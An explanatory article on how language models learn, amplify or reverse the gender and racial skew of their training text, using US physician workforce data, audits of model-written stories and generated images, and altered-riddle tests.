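# How language models reproduce the demographic skew of their training text

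## How a language model picks up patterns from text

A large language model produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word. It learns to do this from a training corpus, a very large collection of web pages, books, news reports, encyclopedia entries, and academic papers that people mostly wrote for other purposes. The model picks up grammar and facts from this text, along with regularities about people, such as how often a doctor is "he" and a nurse "she". The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) illustrates this with a few sentences whose last word a model has to guess. One ends by naming roses and dahlias as flowers. Another reads "The professor said that he", and a model trained on enough sentences like this might come to link professors only with male pronouns.

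Text has a demographic skew when it shows one group in some role more often than another. Much of the research on this skew looks at gender and occupation, where official statistics provide a comparison. The common claim that models simply repeat the skew of their corpus and cannot correct it follows only partly from how training works.

### Predicting the next word

At each step, a language model takes in the text so far and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. In an invented corpus, for example, 1,000 sentences begin "The doctor said that". The next word is "he" in 700 of them and "she" in the other 300.

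The model learns the figure of 70% during training, which reduces a penalty called the cross-entropy loss. At each position in the corpus, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the word that actually came next. A probability of 1 gives a loss of 0 nats, 0.5 gives 0.693 nats and 0.1 gives 2.303 nats. The training program then adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, to lower the average loss.

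Write *p* for the probability that the model gives to "he". Over the 1,000 sentences the average loss is

L(p) = −0.7 ln p − 0.3 ln(1 − p)

The slope of this curve is −0.7/p + 0.3/(1 − p), which is zero only at p = 0.7.

| Probability given to "he" | Average loss (nats) |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.693 |
| 60% | 0.632 |
| 70% | 0.611 |
| 80% | 0.639 |
| 90% | 0.765 |
| 100% | infinite |

When the training text is skewed 70/30, a model that predicts 50/50 has a loss 0.082 nats per sentence higher than one that matches the text, so training moves it back towards 70/30. Training also corrects exaggeration, because a model that predicts 90/10 has an even higher loss than one that predicts 50/50. If a model amplifies a skew, meaning that its output is more skewed than its training text, the cause must lie outside this loss formula.

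The same holds for any number of words. *Know When You're Wrong*, a 2026 paper on model confidence, gives the general result that minimizing cross-entropy is equivalent to minimizing the divergence between the model's distribution and that of the data. The 0.611 nats that remain in the example are unavoidable because the model can't know which pronoun is coming.

Real models only approximate this optimum. A perfect match to the training distribution would take a prohibitive amount of data, so Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, assume only that training will at least find simple corrections that lower the loss. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, give an example. Suppose a model assigns 70% probability to its favored answers, but only 60% of them are right. Lowering that confidence would reduce the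 loss, so training should correct it. In more than 650 tests on mathematics and trivia questions, they found that models with only this kind of training were mostly well calibrated when they answered directly, without working through steps first. That is good evidence for the mechanism, but it concerns right and wrong answers, and a model could pass such a test and still assign the wrong probabilities to pronouns.

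### Choosing a word from the probabilities

A language model produces probabilities for the next word, and a procedure then uses them to pick one. The choice of procedure can make a skew larger in the output than in the training text, even when the model's probabilities reproduce that skew accurately.

The plainest procedure is to draw at random according to the probabilities, which gives "he" in about 700 of 1,000 new sentences. Jurafsky and Martin explain why developers rarely stop there. Unlikely words are so numerous that random draws hit one of them fairly often, and the text turns odd. Developers therefore commonly adjust a setting called temperature, which divides the model's raw scores by a number T before they become probabilities. In the two-word example this amounts to

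p(he) = 0.7^(1/T) / (0.7^(1/T) + 0.3^(1/T))

At T = 1, the probabilities stay at 70% for "he" and 30% for "she". At T = 0.5, both are squared, and "he" rises to 0.49 / (0.49 + 0.09), or about 84%. Always taking the most likely word, known as greedy decoding, raises it to 100%, so the 300 women no longer appear in the output. Raising the temperature above 1 reduces the skew slowly. T = 2 still leaves "he" at 60%, and no temperature takes it below half. Choosing a temperature to make the prose readable therefore also affects the share of men and women in it.

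The effect of temperature depends on how skewed the model's probabilities already are. *SPAGBias*, a 2026 study of the genders that models associate with places, found the expected effect in one DeepSeek model, where a low temperature widened the gap between answers naming a man and answers naming a woman even though their probabilities were nearly identical. Most of the other models hardly responded. *Evaluating the Presence of Sex Bias in Clinical Reasoning*, another 2026 study, had four commercial systems assign a sex to the patients in clinical cases and found no overall effect of temperature between 0.2 and 1.0. Every system labeled all the psychiatry cases female and all the cardiology cases male, which probably explains much of that result. When the odds are already 99 to 1, lowering the temperature can add almost nothing to the majority answer's share, and raising it to 1.5 still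 leaves that share above 95%. *B-score*, a 2025 paper, similarly found that GPT-4o still preferred the digit 7 at a temperature of 1.5.

Settings other than temperature can also change the skew. *Who Gets Unmasked?* (Che, Haque and colleagues, 2026) studied diffusion language models, a newer type that fills in the blanks of a passage in varying order. One such model, LLaDA, gave a 66% probability that a story's manager was a woman, but its default software wrote a woman in 21% of the stories. That software drafts a word for every blank and keeps the drafts with the highest probability, so it tends to discard a less likely pronoun. The order of filling in also adds male-leaning context before the first pronoun is chosen. Someone who audited only the finished stories would have attributed the software's effects to the model.

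### Why a model does more than count

A table of counts would be enough for "The doctor said that", but it would fail on most other sentences, because most long strings of words occur once or never. A model therefore has to combine evidence from similar contexts. *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics* (Nguyen, 2024) compared trained models with simple counting rules that kept some words of the context and dropped others or treated them as wildcards. The more often a context had occurred in training, the closer the model's predictions came to the raw counts for that exact context. For rarer contexts, the model often fell back on counts for parts of them. The best-fitting rule picked the same top word as the model in 79% of cases on children's stories and 68% on Wikipedia. Nguyen chose that rule after seeing the model's prediction, so the figures describe the model's behavior but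 do not explain it. Models can also generalize to combinations that were not in their training text. In *Developmental approach reveals the statistical learning of Neural Language Models*, a 2026 experiment with an artificial language, a model at one stage of learning ranked some combinations absent from its training text above others that were present, but only when the new word belonged to the right category. *Large Language Models Are Biased Because They Are Large Language Models* (Resnik, 2025) describes the underlying process as learning from indirect association, in which two words that never occur together can become linked because both occur with a third.

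A skew can spread to jobs that the corpus barely mentions. The corpus may not contain a single sentence beginning "The vascular surgeon said that", but the model will still give "he" a probability there, based on text about surgeons, hospitals and other subjects that tend to appear near "he". But a few words of context can override the skew. If the previous sentence introduced a Dr. Maria Lopez, the 700-to-300 split in the doctor example hardly affects which pronoun the model predicts.

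### Base models and post-training

A base model has learned only to predict the next piece of text. It continues whatever text it receives, so it may follow a question with an answer or with more questions. Developers turn it into an assistant through later training stages, collectively called post-training.

Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, is a convenient example because its developers released the data and the intermediate versions. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a base model trained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then on another 100 billion chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and general knowledge, and finally on long documents. The second batch deliberately includes instructions and worked reasoning, so even a "base" model may have been trained on some text that resembles an assistant's responses. The base model then goes through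 three stages of post-training.

- **Example answers.** In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns from pairs of prompts and good responses. The loss is the same cross-entropy as before, so the model still moves towards the shares it is shown, except that these are now the shares in the example answers. If half the doctors in those answers were women, training would pull the 70% towards 50%.
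- **Preferences.** The model learns from pairs of answers, one marked as better. *OLMo-Detect*, a 2026 benchmark paper, describes the common method, direct preference optimization (DPO), as training on such pairs directly, where the older reinforcement learning from human feedback first builds a separate model to score answers.
- **Verifiable rewards.** In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a fixed rule checks each answer, for instance whether a sum is correct, and awards one point or none. The typical tasks have nothing to do with pronouns, though training on them can still change the model in other respects.

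Unlike the loss, a reward can favor one answer regardless of how often it appears in the corpus. Suppose raters always preferred the answer with "she". The average reward would then equal the share of answers with "she", and would be highest at 100%. Developers limit this effect by adding a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. In theory, the best compromise multiplies the starting odds of "she" by a fixed factor. With a factor of four, odds of 30 to 70 become 120 to 70, and the share of "she" rises from 30% to 63%.

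There is direct evidence that preference training weakens the link between a model's probabilities and the frequencies in its training text. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of one model, Mistral-7B. The base version and the one trained on example answers were fairly well calibrated, but the version given further preference training was clearly not. Kalai and colleagues point to the same change in GPT-4 after reinforcement learning. The claim that a model must repeat its corpus is therefore strongest for base models and much weaker for the assistants people use.

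### The world, the text and the output

Suppose 60% of the doctors in the invented country are men. The corpus uses "he" for doctors in 70% of cases, and a model at temperature 0.5 writes it in 84%. The skews in the country, the corpus and the output are separate, and only the last two involve the model.

The gap between the first two comes from what people choose to write about. How often something appears in text is a poor guide to how often it occurs in life, which researchers call reporting bias. *The World of an Octopus*, a 2021 study of color words, attributes this bias to the habit of leaving out the obvious, citing a 2013 analysis by Gordon and Van Durme. The 2021 study found that objects with one typical color get a color word less often than objects that come in several. *Visual Commonsense in Pretrained Unimodal and Multimodal Models*, a 2022 paper, repeats a well-known example: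 plane crashes fill far more news text than motorcycle crashes, although motorcycle crashes may well be more common. *Event knowledge in large language models* (2022) makes the general point that text underrepresents likely events and overrepresents unlikely ones.

It is hard to predict in which direction this skews text about occupations. Someone may write "male nurse" because male nurses are unusual, which would overrepresent men in text about nurses. A writer may also use "he" for any doctor out of habit, which would underrepresent women in text about doctors. The evidence above concerns colors and events, so it shows that text can differ from the world but not how large the difference is for doctors.

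A model does not always reproduce reporting bias unchanged. Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022), in *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, asked models for the typical colors of objects. Earlier studies had found that smaller models such as GPT-2 made reporting bias worse. The much larger PaLM and GPT-3 overcame some of it, which suggests that they do more than reproduce which words appear next to each other.

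### What to compare the output with

An output is skewed relative to a reference distribution, the shares it is compared with. Studies use several references, and the same output can look skewed in opposite directions depending on the choice. Suppose 60% of doctors are men, but the training text uses "he" for 70% of them. A model that writes "he" for 60% of doctors matches the workforce, falls ten percentage points short of its training text, and lies ten points above an even split. It might look rather progressive compared with people's stereotypes, as measured by a survey asking who usually does the job. For the workforce, most American studies use US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) figures on who works in each occupation. The next section gives the real figures for doctors. Che and colleagues also use the model's own probabilities as a reference, which lets them separate the effect of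 the model from that of the software that picks the words.

Results for a single occupation also cannot show whether a change affects how often a model shows women across all occupations or how occupations rank from most male to most female. The table below applies the two operations described above, a temperature of 0.5 and a fourfold increase in the odds of "she", to three jobs with invented shares of women in the text.

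| Share of women | In the text | At temperature 0.5 | With odds of "she" × 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carpenter | 3% | 0.1% | 11% |
| Doctor | 30% | 16% | 63% |
| Nurse | 90% | 99% | 97% |
| Average | 41% | 38% | 57% |

The low temperature pushes each job further towards its own extreme but barely moves the average, so a study that reported only averages would miss almost all of this change. The fourfold increase raises the figure for every job and lifts the average by 16 points, well above the average in the text. In both columns the carpenter remains the most male job and the nurse the most female, so a study that reported only the ranking would miss both changes.

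Che and colleagues separate the two changes by fitting a straight line to the logarithms of the odds. A slope above 1 means exaggeration, as in the temperature column, and a shift of the line up or down means a change of level. LLaDA's default software had a slope of 1.80 across 60 occupations. For Qwen, an ordinary word-by-word model, they report that greedy decoding raised the share of women only from 78.6% to 81.7%. This overall share may understate the effect, because movements in opposite directions can cancel out.

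The distinction matters for post-training. Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026), in *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, followed Olmo 3 through its training stages and found that the level of women rose while the occupational stereotypes remained. A uniform preference for "she" would produce that pattern, as the last column shows, but so could other causes.

### Two meanings of "bias"

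People use the word "bias" for a statistical departure from some reference, and also for a harm. Resnik keeps the two apart. In the neutral sense, bias is a predisposition that exists before any evidence about the case at hand, and every system that learns has some. Calling it harmful takes a further judgment about which information a system ought to use, and no loss function supplies that judgment. (Resnik goes on to argue that harmful bias follows from what a language model is, a claim that needs its own discussion.)

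Inaccuracy and harm can each occur without the other. If a model makes half the carpenters in its bedtime stories women, it departs a long way from labor statistics, but it is not obvious who suffers. The reverse case is more troubling. Suppose a hospital program has to guess whether an unnamed doctor is "he" or "she" in a place where 70% of doctors are men. Guessing "he" 70% of the time and "she" 30% of the time would be right 58% of the time. Always guessing "he" would be right 70% of the time, and no strategy does better without more information, but it would be wrong about every woman.

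## US doctors: the workforce and the doctors that models write and draw

In 2025, women were 39.2% of the 1,044,078 active physicians in the United States, according to the Association of American Medical Colleges' *U.S. Physician Workforce Data Dashboard 2026 Key Findings* (2026). AI systems have both overrepresented and underrepresented women relative to that share. At the end of 2023, researchers asked four chatbots for stories about doctors, and most of the doctors in them were women. Another team asked five image generators for pictures of American doctors, and 93% of the doctors shown were men.

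How large either error is depends on which doctors one counts, and there are several reasonable ways to count them.

### The share of women among doctors

Women made up 28.3% of the physician workforce in 2007 and 36.3% in 2019, according to AAMC data reported by Becker's Hospital Review. Healthcare Dive gave about 37% for 2021, and AAMC's *U.S. Physician Workforce Data Dashboard 2024 Key Findings and Definitions* (2024) gave 38.1% for 2023. The share rose by about 0.6 percentage points a year between 2007 and 2023. At that pace, women would make up half of the profession in the early 2040s.

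Women make up a larger share of people entering medicine than of doctors already in it. They are now a majority of US medical students, and in 2021 they were about 47% of residents and fellows, the doctors still in specialist training. Their share of all doctors rises slowly because only a small part of the profession is replaced each year. If 3% of doctors retired annually, a quarter of them women, and the same number of new doctors started work, half of them women, the overall share would rise by 0.75 percentage points a year (3% of the 25-point difference). Many doctors also work well past the usual retirement age. In 2025, 24.3% of active physicians were 65 or older, while 16.5% were under 40.

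The share of US doctors who are women varies much more between specialties than it has changed over time, and it also varies by location. In 2025, women were 67.2% of pediatricians and 65.1% of obstetricians and gynecologists, but 7.0% of orthopedic surgeons.

| Doctors counted | Share of women |
|---|---|
| Orthopedic surgeons, 2025 | 7.0% |
| All active physicians in Utah, 2025 | 28.1% |
| All active physicians, 2007 | 28.3% |
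| All active physicians, 2025 | 39.2% |
| Residents and fellows, 2021 | about 47% |
| All active physicians in Washington, DC, 2025 | 51.3% |
| Pediatricians, 2025 | 67.2% |

Every row gives a correct share of women among some group of American doctors, but a request for "a story about a doctor" doesn't specify which group. The doctor in a bedtime story is quite likely to be a pediatrician, so 67% would be a defensible reference. For a story about someone's first year on the wards, a figure near half is more appropriate. Scoring a model against 39.2% assumes that the fictional doctor is equally likely to be any physician now working in the country, which is a sensible default.

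The source of the data makes a smaller difference. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Women as a percent of total employed in selected occupations, 2011* (2012) put women at 34% of physicians and surgeons in 2011. A straight line between the AAMC figures for 2007 and 2019 gives about 31% for 2011. The Bureau's figure comes from the Current Population Survey, which is based on household interviews about people's jobs, whereas AAMC's *U.S. Physician Workforce Data Dashboard* relies on the American Medical Association's professional records. The two methods may count different people, so a gap of about three points is not surprising.

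### Race and ethnicity

The AAMC's figures include many doctors whose race or ethnicity it does not know. The last column below shows each other group's share with those doctors excluded.

| Group | 2023 | 2025 | 2025, known backgrounds only |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 56.3% | 55.8% | 61.0% |
| Asian | 19.3% | 20.2% | 22.1% |
| Hispanic or Latino | 6.5% | 6.8% | 7.4% |
| Black or African American | 5.2% | 5.4% | 5.9% |
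| Multiracial (non-Hispanic) | 1.4% | 1.7% | 1.9% |
| Other | 1.1% | 1.3% | 1.4% |
| American Indian or Alaska Native | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| Native Hawaiian or Other Pacific Islander | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Unknown | 9.7% | 8.5% | – |

The unknown group contains nearly 89,000 doctors, more than either the Black or the Hispanic group. The AAMC takes race and ethnicity from sources such as medical school and residency applications, giving priority to each doctor's most recent self-reported answer. Older doctors may be missing from those records more often. If so, the last column slightly misstates the real racial and ethnic mix, which differs between older and younger doctors.

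Counting the unknown group inconsistently can also create a false trend. Healthcare Dive reported that about 64% of practicing physicians were White in 2021, and the AAMC's figure for 2023 is 56.3%. A real fall of eight points in two years is unlikely because the profession changes slowly. Leaving out the unknown group raises the 2023 figure to 62.3%, so most of the apparent fall probably comes from the way of counting. The same problem can affect an audit of a model's output. If 61% of the doctors a system generates are White, that share is about five points too high if the researcher's baseline includes doctors of unknown background, and about one point too low if it excludes them. Generated faces and names have no "unknown" category, so the figure that excludes unknowns is usually the better comparison.

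### Why text lags behind the workforce

A training corpus may contain decades of web pages and books, including some about doctors who have since retired. If a corpus had the same amount of text from every year between 2007 and 2025, and each year's text matched that year's workforce, women would be about 34% of the doctors in it. A model that reproduced this corpus exactly would understate women's 2025 share of the workforce by five percentage points, even if the writers had no prejudice.

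Real corpora aren't spread so evenly across the years. They may contain more recent text, which would shorten the lag. But recent text is often about the past. A new novel set in a 1950s hospital, or a new biography of a famous surgeon from that time, adds 1950s doctors to the corpus. The lag alone should leave a model with too few women among its doctors, though reporting bias could move their share either way.

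### Doctors in model-written stories

A large test of chatbots, *Gender Representation of Health Care Professionals in Large Language Model–Generated Stories* (Menz, Kuderer and colleagues, 2024), found the opposite. It covered four models widely used in December 2023 and January 2024. The researchers combined ten opening instructions with ten endings to make 100 prompts. A typical prompt asked for a 100-word story about a surgeon that started with the words "The morning". Each model answered each prompt five times each for medical doctors, surgeons and nurses, which produced 6,000 stories. Three language models identified the main character's pronouns, and the researchers settled unclear cases by hand. The researchers also checked 1,000 stories and found no mistakes.

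| Share of "she/her" | Medical doctors | Surgeons | Nurses |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 50% | 36% | 100% |
| Gemini Pro | 68% | 64% | 100% |
| Llama 2 | 79% | 59% | 100% |
| GPT-4 | 84% | 80% | 98% |
| US Census data, 2022 | 39% | 18% | 88% |

All four models exceeded the workforce figure in every profession, and the overall gap was large. But each model ranked the three jobs as the workforce does, with surgeons the most male and nurses the most female.

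The models departed from the workforce in different ways. In the Census data, the odds that a surgeon is a woman are 18 to 82. Llama 2's odds were between six and seven times the Census odds for surgeons and about six times for doctors, which is close to what a uniform preference for "she" would produce. GPT-4 raised the odds about eightfold for doctors but eighteenfold for surgeons, which nearly closed the gap between the two occupations. A single preference for "she" cannot explain that result if GPT-4 started from the workforce shares. It may have started from different shares, but nobody outside OpenAI knows the shares in its training text.

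Menz and colleagues tested only finished assistants, so their results cannot separate the effects of the training text from those of later training. They suggest that newer models had differently selected training data and more fine-tuning, and they cite earlier work in which GPT-2, a much older model, made about 45% of doctors and 85% of nurses women. In *AI models like ChatGPT think all nurses are women*, Galvin reported for Euronews that Sarah Saxena, an anesthesiologist in Brussels who studies AI images of doctors, thought developers' corrections might have gone too far. That is plausible, but testing it requires comparing several versions of the same model, as Gadhia and colleagues did when they tracked Olmo 3's odds of making a doctor female.

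Whether GPT-3.5 wrote too many women doctors, too few or the right number depends on the reference. Women were half of the doctors in its 500 stories, which matches equal representation but is 11 points above the Census figure that Menz and colleagues used. Half is also close to women's share of residents and far below their share of pediatricians.

#### Personality and seniority

The second part of the study added one descriptive word before the profession, as in "a humble nurse". Thirty of the words described the five personality traits that psychologists commonly measure, half for a high level of a trait and half for a low level. Six more described seniority. This part required another 43,200 prompts.

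GPT-4 wrote a woman in 84% of its stories about doctors with no added description, but in fewer than 12% when the doctor was "arrogant", "impolite" or "unempathetic". With these words, the share of women was also below 12% in the other models' stories, for both doctors and surgeons. With "unimaginative" and "uninquisitive", it was below 13% in every model. "Incompetent" and "procrastinative" had almost as strong an effect, except in GPT-4's stories about doctors, where 31% were still women. The descriptions hardly affected nurses, at least 92% of whom were women in every case.

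The paper interprets this as a stereotype that women should not be angry or arrogant. The training text may well associate arrogant doctors with men, but post-training could produce the same pattern. If raters disliked unflattering portraits of women, a model could learn to make every unpleasant doctor a man. The study included no base models, so it can't separate the two explanations. In either case, an average over neutral prompts would not show the effect.

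The words that marked a doctor as senior were "senior", "chief" and "experienced", and those that marked a doctor as junior were "junior", "trainee" and "inexperienced". GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 wrote significantly fewer women when the doctor or surgeon was senior, and Gemini Pro did so for doctors. The study reported no such drop for GPT-4, so the popular claim that AI makes senior doctors men was too broad even in 2024. The drop matches the direction of the skew in the workforce, where women are a larger share of trainees than of doctors as a whole. Stories that make the chief physician male more often than the trainee could therefore be statistically accurate and still give a girl who reads them the impression that women do not become chief physicians.

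### Doctors in generated images

Image generators learn from pictures and their captions, so they can inherit a skew that is absent from a text corpus. In August 2024, Sang Won Lee of Harvard Medical School and colleagues reported on 1,000 images from five image generators. The four prompts asked for a photo or face of a doctor or physician "in the United States". According to Medical Economics (2024), 82% of the images showed White doctors and 93% showed men. The researchers compared these shares with a workforce that was 63% White and 62% men, according to AuntMinnie's *AI, what does a doctor look like?*

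The five generators erred in different ways. The generator Imagine drew no women in 200 images, and 195 of its doctors were White. DALL-E 2 drew the most women, 42 out of 200. Jasper Art's doctors were nearly all men, but 29% were Black, several times the share of Black doctors in the workforce. A system can overrepresent one minority while drawing almost no women, and a single score for "diversity" would hide this.

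These results come from the same year as the Flinders study but show the opposite gender skew. The two studies don't contradict each other, because one tested text products and the other tested image products, which are trained differently. Together, they rule out any general claim that AI portrays doctors as men or as women.

BMJ Group's *Images do not align with medical workforce statistics* describes a later and much smaller experiment with images made in ChatGPT. In December 2025 Sati Heer-Stavert, a British family doctor who teaches at the University of Warwick, asked GPT-5.1 Thinking for photorealistic headshots of doctors in various specialties. Heer-Stavert varied only the specialty and the words before "doctor", which were "an NHS" (Britain's National Health Service), "a UK" or "a US". Heer-Stavert entered each prompt in a new chat with the memory feature off and kept the first image,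 which gave 24 pictures, eight for each label.

Six of the 24 doctors in the images were women. Women make up about 40% of doctors on the UK specialist register and just under 40% of doctors in the US. The shortfall is weak evidence of skew by itself, because a generator with a 40% chance of drawing a woman each time would produce six or fewer in 24 images about one time in ten.

All six women were in obstetrics and gynecology or in pediatrics, two for each label, and everyone in the other specialties was a man. Women hold between 61% and 66% of the posts in those two fields, according to British and American figures quoted by the BMJ Group. If each doctor's sex were drawn at random from those shares, all six would be women only about 6% of the time, and the 18 men make the full result even less likely. The pictures look more like the result of always choosing the more common sex in each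 specialty, as greedy decoding always chooses the most likely next word. The commercial models' choice of patients' sex in the clinical cases described earlier was similarly all-or-nothing.

This kind of error is easy to miss when checking a single specialty. A pediatrician is more likely to be a woman, and an orthopedic surgeon is much more likely to be a man, so each picture is reasonable on its own. But the full set has too few women, and it includes no male pediatricians or female orthopedic surgeons.

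The label affected race just as sharply. All eight "NHS" doctors appeared to be from an ethnic minority and all eight "UK" doctors appeared White, although 58% of doctors on the UK specialist register identify as White. Heer-Stavert suggests that the system may have emphasized what is distinctive about the NHS workforce instead of reproducing its actual proportions. Six of the eight "US" doctors appeared White, compared with 56% of the workforce, and the other two were the only women among the eight. With eight pictures, the US result is compatible with chance, but the contrast between "NHS" and "UK" is unlikely to be due to chance. Heer-Stavert's article is a feature in the journal's Christmas issue and was not externally peer reviewed. Judging a person's race or sex from a generated face is also subjective, as Heer-Stavert acknowledges.

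Saxena's team had found a similar division within one specialty. When they asked ChatGPT and the image generator Midjourney to depict anesthesiologists, the women worked with children or in obstetrics and the men worked in cardiac care. Nearly all the department heads were men.

### Guessing which of two people is the doctor

Another kind of test describes two people and asks the model which one is the doctor, rather than having it invent someone for a story or picture. In *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, Vitali and Banaji (2026) gave GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, both from before the current generation of models, an experiment previously run on people. A man and a woman work at the same American hospital, one as a doctor and the other as a nurse. The model estimates the chance that the man is the doctor, then estimates it again after learning that either the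 man or the woman recently performed surgery. It also estimates how many male and female doctors and nurses perform surgery.

Bayes' rule determines what the second estimate should be. Write *q* for the initial probability that the woman is the doctor, *d* for the share of female doctors who perform surgery and *n* for the share of female nurses who do. If the woman performed surgery, the probability that she is the doctor is

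P = q·d / (q·d + (1 − q)·n)

If a woman has a 30% initial probability of being a doctor rather than a nurse, and 20% of doctors and 1% of nurses perform surgery, then learning that she performs surgery raises the probability to 0.06 / 0.067, or about 90%. For a man with an initial probability of 70%, the same evidence raises it to about 98%. The gap between them shrinks from 40 percentage points to about 8. If nurses never perform surgery, *n* is zero and the probability is 100% for both, whatever the initial probabilities were.

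The models put *n* at exactly zero in at least 99% of their answers, so by their own figures, whoever had performed surgery had to be the doctor. Claude always gave this answer when it first estimated how many doctors and nurses operate. When it judged the two people first, its typical answer was 95%, although its estimates implied 100%. Vitali and Banaji nevertheless found both models close to human performance on this task.

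They then asked the models to evaluate a hypothetical person who had reasoned in the same way. Cao and colleagues had shown in 2019 that people who correctly judge a surgeon more likely to be a man will condemn someone else for saying so, often as sexist. The models did this too, more than people did. A model can evidently use a statistical difference between men and women in its own estimates and still criticize others for mentioning it. Asking a model for its opinion of a stereotype is therefore a poor way for an auditor to find out whether the stereotype affects its answers.

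### The surgeon riddle

In the hospital experiment, one sentence about surgery was enough to outweigh the assumption that doctors are men, but an old riddle shows that clear information in the text does not always do so. A boy and his father are in a car accident, and the boy goes to hospital. The surgeon sees him and says, "I can't operate on this boy. He's my son!" How is this possible? The traditional answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. The riddle has circulated since the 1970s and puzzles people who assume that a surgeon must be a man. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025), a philosophical paper on whether language models have minds, notes that the surgeon might equally be the boy's other father, and that models reliably give the traditional answer.

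In a study published in *npj Digital Medicine* in July 2025, Shelly Soffer and colleagues changed the riddle to state outright that the boy's father is the surgeon. Some models still answered that the surgeon was the boy's mother, according to Mount Sinai, the New York hospital group whose researchers took part. *Deflating Deflationism* describes further variations, citing examples that Riley Goodside collected in 2024. Models gave the same answer when the text said that the mother had died, and when it emphasized that the surgeon was male.

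The mistake runs against the demographic skew. A model relying on the association between surgeons and men would correctly answer "father", which is also the word in the text. The word "mother" must come from elsewhere, most obviously the original riddle, which appears on many web pages followed by its solution. Nguyen's results suggest that models follow the raw counts most closely for such frequent passages. The altered riddle shares nearly all its words with one of the most familiar passages about surgeons on the web, and the few words that differ have to outweigh hundreds of repetitions of the old answer.

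Another possible explanation is that developers train their assistants not to assume that surgeons are men, and a model might have learned this too thoroughly. The surgeon riddle can't rule this out, but models make the same kind of error on other altered problems that have nothing to do with gender, which counts against it as a full explanation. Soffer's team also altered a classic medical ethics case in which religious parents refuse a blood transfusion that would save their child. In the altered version, the parents have already agreed to the transfusion, but many models still recommended overriding the parents' refusal.

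Researchers have since repeated this kind of test with many more puzzles. Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025), in *PHANTOM RECALL*, made 149 altered versions of 25 classic logic puzzles. The best of the 11 models were nearly perfect on the originals but did much worse on the altered versions, often repeating the standard solution when it no longer fitted. Asking for more structured reasoning narrowed the gap but did not close it. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) altered 97 famous puzzles to make their answers obvious, and every model did worse on these easy versions than on the originals.

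*The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) tested nine newer models on 30 riddles and altered versions of them. In one riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and rides out on Sunday. The answer is that Sunday is his horse. In the altered version he leaves on Monday, so there is no trick. The models averaged 84.9% on the originals and 50.7% on the altered versions, while 100 people averaged 50.5% on the originals and 80.5% on the altered versions.

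| Model | Test | Original puzzles | Altered puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* | 75.3% | 19.6% |
| o3 | *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* | 87.6% | 74.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | Fascendini and colleagues | 86.0% | 43.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Fascendini and colleagues | 97.7% | 34.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Fascendini and colleagues | 96.0% | 86.0% |

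The two tests used different puzzles, so only figures within the same row are comparable. Fascendini and colleagues ran all the models without extended reasoning, in which a model works through a problem at length before it answers. Extended reasoning might well catch some of these errors. Even without it, Gemini 3.1 Pro lost only ten points, so learning from text does not inevitably produce this failure.

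The same study contains the most direct evidence for memorization. The researchers gave each model the first 40% of a riddle's words and asked for the rest. Two of the models reproduced 43% of the riddles almost word for word. The better a model had memorized a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original and the less likely it was to solve the altered version. Poor reading ability would lower both scores, so it wouldn't explain this pattern.

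The surgeon riddle was not among the 30, so its place in this pattern is a fairly safe inference. A test could settle the question by completely rewording the riddle while keeping its logic, a method that *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* describes for 64 of its simplified puzzles. The new version might describe a girl stranded on a mountain with her aunt, and a helicopter pilot who is the girl's father and is too upset to fly. If a model correctly identifies the pilot as the father but still identifies the surgeon as the mother, the familiar wording is the cause. If it identifies the pilot as the mother too, an overlearned correction for gender becomes the more likely cause.

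*Deflating Deflationism* compares the error to a human one, the Moses illusion. People who are asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark answer "two", even though they know the ark was Noah's. In both cases, a familiar question triggers the learned answer before the details have any effect.

A famous test of bias becomes less useful for studying demographic skew once it is part of the training text. A model that answers "mother" to the original riddle may have only memorized the answer, and could still write a hundred stories in which every surgeon is a man. The altered riddle is losing its value in the same way. Users have posted correct answers from newer models, some of which identify it as a variation on the classic, but many articles now discuss that variation and its answer, so the models may have memorized that answer too.

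## Models trained on text from other periods and countries

If a model learns its picture of doctors from its training text, the same kind of training on different text should produce a different picture. Researchers have tried this with text from earlier periods and other countries. The longest record comes from word embeddings, a technique older than today's chatbots.

### How an embedding gives an occupation a gender

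A word embedding is a list of numbers, often about 300, that represents one word. A program computes the list from the words that appear near that word in text, so words with similar neighbors get similar numbers. "Nurse" and "physician" have similar lists, for example, because both appear near words like "hospital". Each list can be treated as an arrow in space, and the cosine of the angle between two arrows measures how closely the words are associated. A higher cosine means a closer association; it is 1 if the arrows point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

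Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan, in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, which *Science* published in 2017, turned this closeness into a gender score. They chose eight female words (female, woman, girl, sister, she, her, hers, daughter) and eight male counterparts. The score of an occupation word *w* is

s(w) = (average cosine with the female words − average cosine with the male words) / standard deviation of all 16 cosines

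Suppose "nurse" has an average cosine similarity of 0.45 with the female words and 0.30 with the male words, and the standard deviation is 0.10. Its score is the difference, 0.15, divided by 0.10, which is 1.5. A negative score would mean the word is closer to the male words. Scores always fall between -2 and 2.

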